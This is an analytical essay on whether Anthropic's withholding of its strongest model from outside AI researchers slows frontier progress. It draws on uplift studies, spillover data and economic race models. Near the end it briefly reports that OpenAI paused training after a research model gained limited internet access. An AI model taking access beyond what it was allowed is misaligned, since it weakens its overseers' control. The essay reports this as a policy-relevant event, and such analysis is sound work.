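Anthropic has run into this problem with its own tests. In February, its assessments of research ability were approaching their limits, and it hoped to develop new ones. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). It still described its unreleased Model 2 as noticeably better on many internal tasks. When tests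 can no longer distinguish between models, a company presumably has to rely more on its staff's impressions, the kind of evidence METR had criticised.

METR has responded by building harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months. The new report adds tasks that take people far longer and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the original trend, a fallback that is four months older than the withheld model can handle tasks about half as long. Its user won't necessarily work at half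 the speed, because people can break a long job into shorter ones and check each result, but they will have to do more of the planning themselves.

Models do much worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A user loses nothing when Anthropic withholds help that neither model can give, so this kind of work, like the waiting time, is part of the share of research that the restriction doesn't affect.

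### Comparing stronger and weaker models directly

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing how people do AI research with a Fable model and with its fallback (Opus 4.8 in June, Opus 5 now). Two recent studies come close.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

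On that task, somebody who had to use the older model lost about 45 per cent of their speed. This is the right kind of comparison and the loss is large, but it comes from a single task, which suits AI well because a program can time the script and check whether a change helped. The result probably overstates what a blocked user loses, because Opus 4.6 is two versions older than the first fallback and even weaker compared with Opus 5. The time measured was active human work, which presumably excludes much of the wait for chips.

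How much speed a blocked user loses over a whole research project depends on how much of the project resembles this task. If such work takes up half the time of a researcher using the older model, being limited to that model reduces their overall speed by about 22 per cent. If it takes up a tenth, the reduction is 4.5 per cent.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them. Their test has eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a common AI chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked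 through the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each problem is the standard for the models.

They then asked how much chip time each model needed to reach a given score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The figure was 1.68 for Fable 5.1, the restricted model, and 0.84 for Opus 4.8, the fallback from June, so Fable 5.1 needed half as much chip time as Opus 4.8. The intervals for those two models are wide and overlap heavily. Jaffe and Sherburn say the errors are strongly correlated across models, which makes the ratio between the two somewhat more trustworthy than the overlap suggests, but they trust the trend more than any one model's figure. On that trend, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

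If a blocked researcher needs twice the chip time for the same result, the effect is similar to losing half of the lab's research chips. In Greenblatt's formula, that slows progress by about 27 per cent, over four times the loss from slower labour in the earlier example. For a team short of chips, bad advice about experiments may therefore delay research more than slow coding does.

A team with spare chips would lose less, because an older model often reaches a decent answer eventually but uses more computing power to get there. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores after the full 40 hours, ignoring how quickly each model got there, improvement was much slower, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration.

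These problems are tidier than most research because the model receives a reliable score after every submission. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out their own measure of success. Efficiency relative to the experts, who had kept the normal setup, fell by roughly half for Opus 5 and slightly more for the much older Opus 4.5, so the gap between the models did not narrow. With only four problems, this is weak evidence against the idea that a better model's advantage disappears once the work gets messy.

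The study provides less evidence about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no components new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts did much the same, so on problems of this size a blocked user loses only help with tuning and combining methods.

TasteVal also compares Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's limits cover, with Opus 5, the current fallback. Opus 5.5 was significantly more efficient under the normal setup. Jaffe and Sherburn then made Opus 5 think for much longer between experiments, up to 200,000 tokens at a time. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53 per cent more money, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. With the longer thinking, they could no longer statistically distinguish it from Opus 5.5. It cost 42 per cent more to run than Opus 5.5, but an Opus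 5.5 attempt cost only $282 on average, compared with more than $9,000 for a human expert's. The test had only six problems, so the models may still differ in efficiency. Still, a well-funded lab that Anthropic blocks could probably recover part of the lost speed by paying for longer thinking from the fallback.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused one of the eight problems and worked on the other seven. The problems include pretraining and selecting training data, so the limits evidently allow a good deal of AI research, at least on one chip. A lab that trains on thousands of chips would run into the limits more often.

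A loss of 10 to 25 per cent seems plausible for a research team that has to use the fallback for everything. The METR trial suggests a loss near the upper end, but it used an older model than the real fallback. The loss could be lower because the team can pay for more thinking or switch to a rival's model. If the limits affect only a fifth of the team's work, the loss is about 2 to 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, a year's research takes about two and a half weeks longer.

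## Does slowing outsiders slow the frontier?

The frontier moves at the pace of the leading developer. If that developer is the restricting lab, the frontier would move as fast as before even if outsiders lost 11 per cent of their research speed, as in the earlier worked example, or half of it. The restriction slows the frontier only if it holds back a lab that would otherwise have taken the lead, cuts off outside research that the leader uses, or leaves the leader so far ahead that it chooses to slow down. The calculations below assume that the leader doesn't slow down by choice.

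In these calculations, a month of progress is how far the leading lab advances in a month at today's pace, when everyone can use the best model. Outsiders start six months of progress behind the leading lab.

### When another lab takes the lead

Leads in AI can be short-lived. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes Google as a former front-runner that has lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and is trying to catch up for the second time in four years.

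Suppose a rival six months behind makes 15 months of progress a year while the leader makes 12. It would pass the leader after two years. If losing access to the leader's model slows the rival by 11 per cent, it makes 13.35 months of progress a year and takes almost four and a half years to pass the leader. At the end of the third year, the frontier is three months of progress behind where it would otherwise have been. The frontier slows in this way only if the rival is faster than the leader and still depends on the leader's model for part of its speed.

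The restricting lab may also not be the leader. A lab can be ahead overall and still be weak at the work that speeds up research. Three DeepMind engineers, for example, told Fortune that their company's delays came from failing to prioritise AI coding. Suppose a leader like this is two months ahead of the restricting lab, writes much of its code with that lab's model, and loses 11 per cent of its speed when the lab cuts it off. The frontier loses 1.3 months of progress in the first year. But the restricting lab keeps its full speed and catches up after about eighteen months. It then leads, and the frontier stays two months behind where it would have been. However much help the leader loses, the delay can't exceed the original gap between the two labs.

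A leading lab usually has a good model of its own, so it would lose much less than this. Anthropic also does not seem to have been in second place in June. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay critical of the policy, calls Fable 5 the most capable model to date on multiple benchmarks.

### Spillover from outsiders to the leader

Even a secure leader may use ideas from outside. Let *s* be the share of its progress that comes from outsiders' research, and *d* the share of their research speed that outsiders lose. The leader's own work continues at full speed and the outside part slows by *d*, so

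leader's progress in a year = 12 × (1 − *s* × *d*) months

With *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.11, the frontier slows by 2.2 per cent. The leader makes 11.74 months of progress in a year instead of 12, which puts the frontier about eight days behind. The table gives the delay in days for other values. Losses of 3 and 25 per cent are near the low and high ends of the earlier estimates.

| Share of the leader's progress that comes from outsiders | Outsiders lose 3% | Outsiders lose 11% | Outsiders lose 25% |
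|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day | 4 days | 9 days |
| 20% | 2 days | 8 days | 18 days |
| 40% | 4 days | 16 days | 37 days |

In the middle case, outsiders make 10.68 months of progress, so the leader's lead grows from 6 months to about 7.1. The restriction widens the lead by four times as much as it slows the frontier. That ratio doesn't depend on how much speed outsiders lose (*d*), because the frontier slows by *s* × *d* and the lead grows by (1 − *s*) × *d*, where *s* is the share of the leader's progress that comes from outsiders. A more effective restriction would slow the frontier more, but it would widen the lead in the same proportion. A restriction slows the frontier more than it widens the lead only if more than half of the leader's progress comes from outsiders.

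The model leaves out two things that would make both effects smaller. Outside work takes time to reach the leader, and if it takes six months, the frontier loses only about half as much progress in the first year. Outsiders also learn from the leader. If two-fifths of their progress comes from the leader's research, they slow by about 7 per cent overall instead of 11. The frontier then slows by 1.4 per cent, and the lead grows by 0.7 months instead of 1.1.

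### How the lead compounds

Suppose the leader's own models make its research 20 per cent faster each year, so that it makes 12, 14.4 and then 17.3 months of progress in successive years, measured at today's pace. How the lead changes depends on whether the help available to outsiders also improves. The table shows the lead in months of progress, ignoring spillover.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
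|---|---|---|---|
| Leader doesn't accelerate, outsiders 11% slower | 7.3 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Leader accelerates, outsiders stay 11% slower | 7.3 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Leader accelerates, outsiders' pace never improves | 7.3 | 11.0 | 17.6 |

Anthropic's current policy is closer to the middle row, because its fallback model has already improved since June. When the fallback improves alongside the best model, compounding adds little. The bottom row would apply only if Anthropic froze the fallback and outsiders found no better substitute, including among their own models. Even then, the lead would be shorter in calendar time, because the leader would be moving faster and would have covered those 17.6 months of progress in about twelve months.

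The 20 per cent figure is invented, and estimates of the real speed-up differ widely. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic employees informally estimated that Mythos sped up their research by around 4 times, while Greenblatt estimated 1.55 times. Both figures are second-hand. The post also points out that the gap may be modest because Anthropic could have managed with Opus 4.8, and so could an outsider that has to use it.

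Some of this compounding would happen even if Anthropic blocked nobody. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argued that frontier companies can run more copies of the best AIs on their own research than competitors can, because they have more chips. The essay described the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and predicted that they would grow. A rival with full access to Fable but a tenth of the computing power would still fall behind, so the restriction accounts for only part of any growing lead.

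### How much of the leader's progress comes from outside?

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is the most famous example of spillover. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and others built on it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer improved models as much as a sevenfold increase in computing power would have. That is about 20 per cent of nine years' gains from better algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale because such gains multiply.

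In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over LSTMs. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the "Chinchilla" result, which corrected how developers divided computing power between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two published ideas make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation spans a very wide range, since none of the models they trained had more than 29 million parameters.

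We can't conclude that *s* is 0.88, because both ideas came from Google, which had more computing power than almost anyone. Epoch AI notes more generally that many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from organisations with a lot of computing power. The history therefore shows that big labs relied heavily on what other big labs published, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they rely on universities or small companies. It also suggests that spillover is uneven. In most years an 11 per cent slowdown outside might barely slow the leader, but occasionally it might delay an advance as important as the transformer by several months.

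Better algorithms are also only part of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of more computing power, techniques shared across the field and techniques particular to one company. Shared techniques made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the computing power used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared techniques account for about 19 per cent of the combined gain from these two sources, close to the 0.2 in the example.

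That figure is better treated as an upper limit for this period, because the shared techniques include some that the leader invented and published. The data also end before most of the recent growth in reasoning models, and they come mainly from one test of general knowledge and reasoning. If bigger training runs do supply four-fifths of progress, withholding help would also slow outsiders less. An 11 per cent loss of research speed would reduce their overall progress by only about 2 per cent, and the leader's lead would grow much more slowly than in the tables above.

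Economists have studied spillover in other industries. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise research spending by 10 per cent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. If research speed responded in the same proportion, *s* would be 0.2 to 0.3. But market value is a poor stand-in for research speed, and most industries don't depend on computing power as AI does.

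*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) gives a reason for a lower estimate. Labs pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. Two companies that supply such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year. Outside observers may credit the resulting improvement to better algorithms when it came from data a lab bought. Progress from purchased data would not slow if academics lost access to Fable.

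DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is the most obvious recent source of ideas from outside the leading American labs. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek saved computing power by using a more compact form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to each other), an architecture that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, and lower-precision arithmetic. The most effective of these methods work best at scale, so a lab with ten times DeepSeek's computing power might gain more from them than DeepSeek did.

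It is hard to tell whether the leading closed labs have adopted DeepSeek's versions. Epoch AI notes that labs with plenty of computing power can copy those with little, especially when the models are open, and that big labs still follow the academic literature. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. A closed lab could therefore take an idea from an open one without outsiders knowing.

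### Less publishing at the top, more sharing below

Leading labs now share less of their research than they did when the transformer was introduced. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (April 2025) relayed a press report that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Start-ups also publish little. A July preprint, described in an article that Roughly Daily reproduced, found that more than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion have never played a leading role in a scientific paper.

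Conference records show a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose to 11 per cent in 2020 and fell to 9 per cent by 2022. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited other industry-funded papers, which may mean companies use less academic work than before. Citations are only a rough guide, since they record what authors acknowledge, not what improved a company's models.

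Outsiders' papers have become much easier to use. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13 to 69 per cent. A leading lab that wants to try an academic idea can now often run the original code the same day.

So the leader probably gets less from its closed rivals than it once did, and perhaps more from each open paper. A value of *s* between 0.1 and 0.3 would fit most of this evidence, but nobody has measured it directly for a lab like Anthropic. It also matters which outsiders slow down. If the restriction mainly delays a secretive competitor, the frontier hardly slows, because the leader never sees that competitor's work. It slows more if the restriction delays universities and open-weight developers. Many of the Chinese rivals Anthropic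 worries about also publish, so delaying them could slow the frontier too. By Stanford HAI's count, China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

### Howard's counter-proposal

Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. In a Twitter thread, which Willison (2026) reprinted, he argued that a lab which calls for slowing down, and has the best model, should make sure its own staff can't use that model for frontier research, while everyone else still can. He said this would stop the frontier from advancing and avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather open up AI self-improvement to as many people as possible.

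With *s* = 0.2 and an 11 per cent loss for anyone without access to the best AI model, the same model as before gives these results after one year, in months of progress.

| Who loses research help from the best model | Frontier advances by | Outsiders advance by | Lead, starting from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Outsiders (Anthropic's policy) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| The leader (Howard's proposal) | 10.9 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
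| Everyone (a common rule) | 10.7 | 10.7 | 6.0 |

Howard's rule slows the frontier four times as much as Anthropic's and narrows the lead instead of widening it, so he is right about the direction of both effects he cares about. But his claim that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance" doesn't follow, because the top lab would still have its researchers, its chips and the second-best model. It would lose the same uplift that outsiders lose today, which is useful but accounts for a modest part of its speed.

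The slowdown is also limited, because a leader that holds back alone can delay the frontier at most by the length of its own lead. After that, another lab is ahead. If the loss stayed at 11 per cent, outsiders would catch up after nearly six years, and by then the frontier would have lost six months of progress. If the top lab stopped frontier research altogether, outsiders would catch up in six months, with the same total loss. The rule would then apply to the new top lab, but it would have less effect. When two labs are nearly level, the second-best model is almost as good as the best, so a lab loses very little by giving up the best one.

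Anthropic has made a version of this objection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but that it wouldn't pause alone, because the "least cautious" developers could then catch up. This is a reasonable answer to Howard, but it defends Anthropic's lead rather than a slower frontier. A company spokesperson quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* also defended the lead, on national-security grounds. The spokesperson said that America and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to erode it. Anyone who accepts that argument should want the lead to grow, whether or not the frontier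 slows.

For a few weeks in June, the leader, Anthropic, lost access to its best model. The government's export order covered foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, and *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* reports that the company had to suspend both its own and the public's access. If losing the model slowed progress by 11 per cent, three weeks without it would set Anthropic back about two days. That delay is far too small to detect, so we can't use the episode to determine how much a longer restriction would slow the leader.

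Howard's rule would also be hard to check. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI firms, assumes that others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, once it deploys them. During that delay, nobody outside can be sure which lab leads. Inspectors would then have to establish what the top lab's staff were using the model for, when the same assistant may write code for both a customer product and a training run. Even METR's investigation, which Anthropic had agreed to, ended with heavy redactions.

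A rule based on public rankings would be easier to enforce but could backfire. A lab could keep its strongest model out of the rankings by not releasing it, and still use it for research. Outsiders would then get no help from that model.

Labs would also have less reason to build the best model, because they would pay for it and their rivals would get the research benefit. Epoch AI, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow, similarly argues that leaders would have less incentive to do research if followers could copy every advance without paying for experiments. People who want a slower frontier might welcome that, but the rule would also bring more labs within reach of first place, each with access to the best research assistant until it took the lead. If close competition makes labs less careful, the more crowded race would offset some of the benefit of slowing the leader.

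## Does a longer lead make labs race less?

A restriction that barely affects the leader's own research could still slow the frontier if the leader took more time once its rivals fell further behind. The supporters' case depends heavily on this, because lost spillover delays the frontier by days or weeks a year, while a leader that felt safe enough to spend three extra months testing each new model could delay it by much more. A longer lead should slow a lab that hurries because its rivals are close, but it may not slow one that hurries because the next model will make it a lot of money.

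### Effort in patent races

In a patent race, two firms spend money on research and the first to finish takes the prize. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models such a race when luck also affects progress. It finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. When the firms are level, one more advance may decide the race, so it is worth spending a lot to make. If one firm is far ahead, the follower has little chance and saves its money, and the leader can ease off because it will probably win anyway. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) finds much the same in a simpler two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

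Patent-race models support the case for withholding, because in them anything that sets rivals back also reduces the leader's effort. But a patent race ends when somebody wins the patent, whereas a lab that loses the race to build one AI model can compete again on the next. A follower six months behind therefore has much less reason to give up, and the leader has less reason to relax.

People in experiments only partly behave as the theory predicts. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the model of Harris and Vickers and found limited support for it. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted, and leaders did not invest more than close followers. Kassab and Xie (2025) found behavior closer to the theory in another patent-race experiment. Tied players put in the most effort, leaders put in less, and followers put in the least.

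In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues ran an experiment that varied how much profit two firms made when their technology was equal, with lower profits representing stiffer competition. Stiffer competition led firms with equal technology to invest more in research, presumably to escape the low profits. It led lagging firms to invest less, especially when little time remained, because catching up had become less rewarding. The experiment didn't vary the length of a lead, so it supports the case for withholding only indirectly. But it suggests that labs with nearly identical products have a strong reason to push ahead.

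### Care in a race to build AI

None of those experiments involved danger, and a lab with a long lead could take more care without reducing its effort, by doing as much research as before but devoting more of it to safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams choose when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

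Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.4, and a lead of 0.3 allows 0.6. Safety rises in direct proportion to the lead until the leader is completely safe, which is the relationship supporters of withholding need.

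The result also depends on enmity, which withholding might increase. In the earlier example, a year of withholding lengthened the lead by 18 per cent, from 6 months to 7.1. In this model, an 18 per cent rise in enmity would cancel the gain in safety. Nobody has measured enmity between AI labs, but rivals who see a restriction as an attack will presumably feel more of it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a company forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance that the company would lose all its earnings if it won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a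 prize.

The preregistered hypotheses failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

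Position had a weaker effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in the other. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice by almost a fifth. If a lead makes anyone more cautious, it seems to be players who are already careful, so it may do little to restrain a lab that became the leader by taking risks.

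Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. That counts against withholding, which pushes every other lab further back. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that the mere possibility of one country using superintelligence to dominate the rest might set off an arms race between states. Real labs that are behind also train powerful models, and any of them could cause an accident. The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves this out, because it assumes that only the winner builds anything, so a losing team's carelessness does no harm.

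### When both rivals would suffer from a disaster

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms with a shared reason to hold back. Each can advance at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate below that maximum. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

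Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's capability. If the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two equally capable firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, they can, and racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.

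In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. A leader that slows to a safe pace until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races from the start. Slowing down is the better choice if the leader expects its rival to hold back after catching up.

In the cooperative outcome, the leader gives up its lead. A longer lead means a greater sacrifice, because the leader has a larger profit advantage to lose and must wait longer for the rival to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the follower has a reason to hurry, since delay would make the leader less willing to wait. By the same logic, a restriction that slows the follower weakens the leader's reason to hold back, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues predict. The predictions differ because the leader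 in Armstrong and colleagues' model uses its lead to take precautions and still wins, while the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model gains safety by letting the rival catch up.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. If a rival sees each new capability only when a firm deploys it, after a delay of *L*, the firm can race secretly and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival can respond. With a six-month delay and safety progress at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), the hidden lead is three months. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could benefit from letting evaluators such as METR report on their internal models.

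Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about openness. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to about 67 per cent if all capabilities are public, because a leader that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions. The teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot use the information to enforce a bargain. AI labs release new systems every few months and watch each other constantly, so their situation is closer to the newer model.

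### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. It devotes a fixed 5 per cent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

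| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
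| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The research shares differ so much because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A lab that halves its research share delays the end of takeoff from 18 months to only about 22. Delaying it to 69 months requires labs to almost stop capability research while safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent.

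A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative danger by enough to justify the wait. Gan calls this minimum reduction the lab's hurdle. With *N* labs, it is

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent, which reflects the labs' preference for earlier profits. Commercial leadership is worth a share π of everything at stake, set at one half. The sensitivity κ is 7.5 per cent a month, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by about 2.5. For three labs, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, it is 0.25 per cent a month.

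Most of the difference comes from the prize. A lab that finishes a month earlier improves its odds at its rivals' expense, but if all labs finish a month earlier, nobody's odds change. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The two effects multiply each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates 91 per cent of the extra risk from racing if Gan does it first, but 39 per cent if Gan does it after removing the other effect.

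The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The 69-month result depends on these choices. The common rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe.

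If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule still reduces research to 0.72 per cent of computing power and the risk to 3.8 per cent. If the chance is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because labs would want to go faster than that even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not specific to a fast takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average, but many researchers may still put the risk too low for these results to apply.

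The table gives some support for withholding. If a restriction drove one of three labs out of the race, the takeoff period would grow from 18 to 28 months and the risk would fall to 53 per cent. But a 2 to 25 per cent loss of research speed seems unlikely to drive a large lab out.

The model doesn't directly show what a growing lead would do, because its labs are identical and finish together. The contest formula gives a rough estimate. For three level labs, finishing a month sooner adds 2.5 per cent to a lab's expected payoff by improving its odds of winning the prize. The gain is 2.39 per cent for a lab six months ahead of two level rivals, and 2.35 per cent for a lab 7.1 months ahead. The longer lead therefore reduces the leader's gain from hurrying by less than 2 per cent. Even with a full year's lead, the gain is 2.1 per cent. The leader does race a little less, as Harris and Vickers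 would predict, but the effect is tiny.

Sharing works much better than a lead in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the shared frontier, so each would take full account of the danger it added. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, because labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read the results too. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players who had just benefited from spillovers invested more in the next round, which is another reason to doubt that sharing would slow labs. Lifting Anthropic's restriction would not bring about this kind of sharing, because it would give outsiders access to a model but not to the findings behind it.

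In this model, one lab's restraint reduces the risk far less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If a leader used its lead to slow down, its rivals would slow down somewhat too, but most of the risk would remain.

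### Has any lab slowed down because it was ahead?

Anthropic's safety policy links slowing down to being ahead. In February 2026 the company dropped its earlier promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Time* magazine reported that the new version commits Anthropic to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A longer lead makes the first condition easier to meet, so on paper the policy provides the mechanism that supporters of withholding have in mind. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and it can drop the delay if it decides that it has lost the lead.

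There is little sign so far that Anthropic's lead has slowed its research. Anthropic appears to have led for much of 2026, yet METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. We can't know whether Anthropic would have moved even faster with a close rival, but a lab using its lead to take more time would probably not speed up this much.

Anthropic has been slower to release some models. In August it had no plan to release Model 2, its stronger internal system. A company with a lead loses little business by being cautious in this way, because it can keep selling the best public model while holding back a stronger one. Holding the stronger model back protects the public from its misuse, but staff can still use it for research, so the frontier keeps moving.

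OpenAI has paused some of its research. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, Axios reported at the time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

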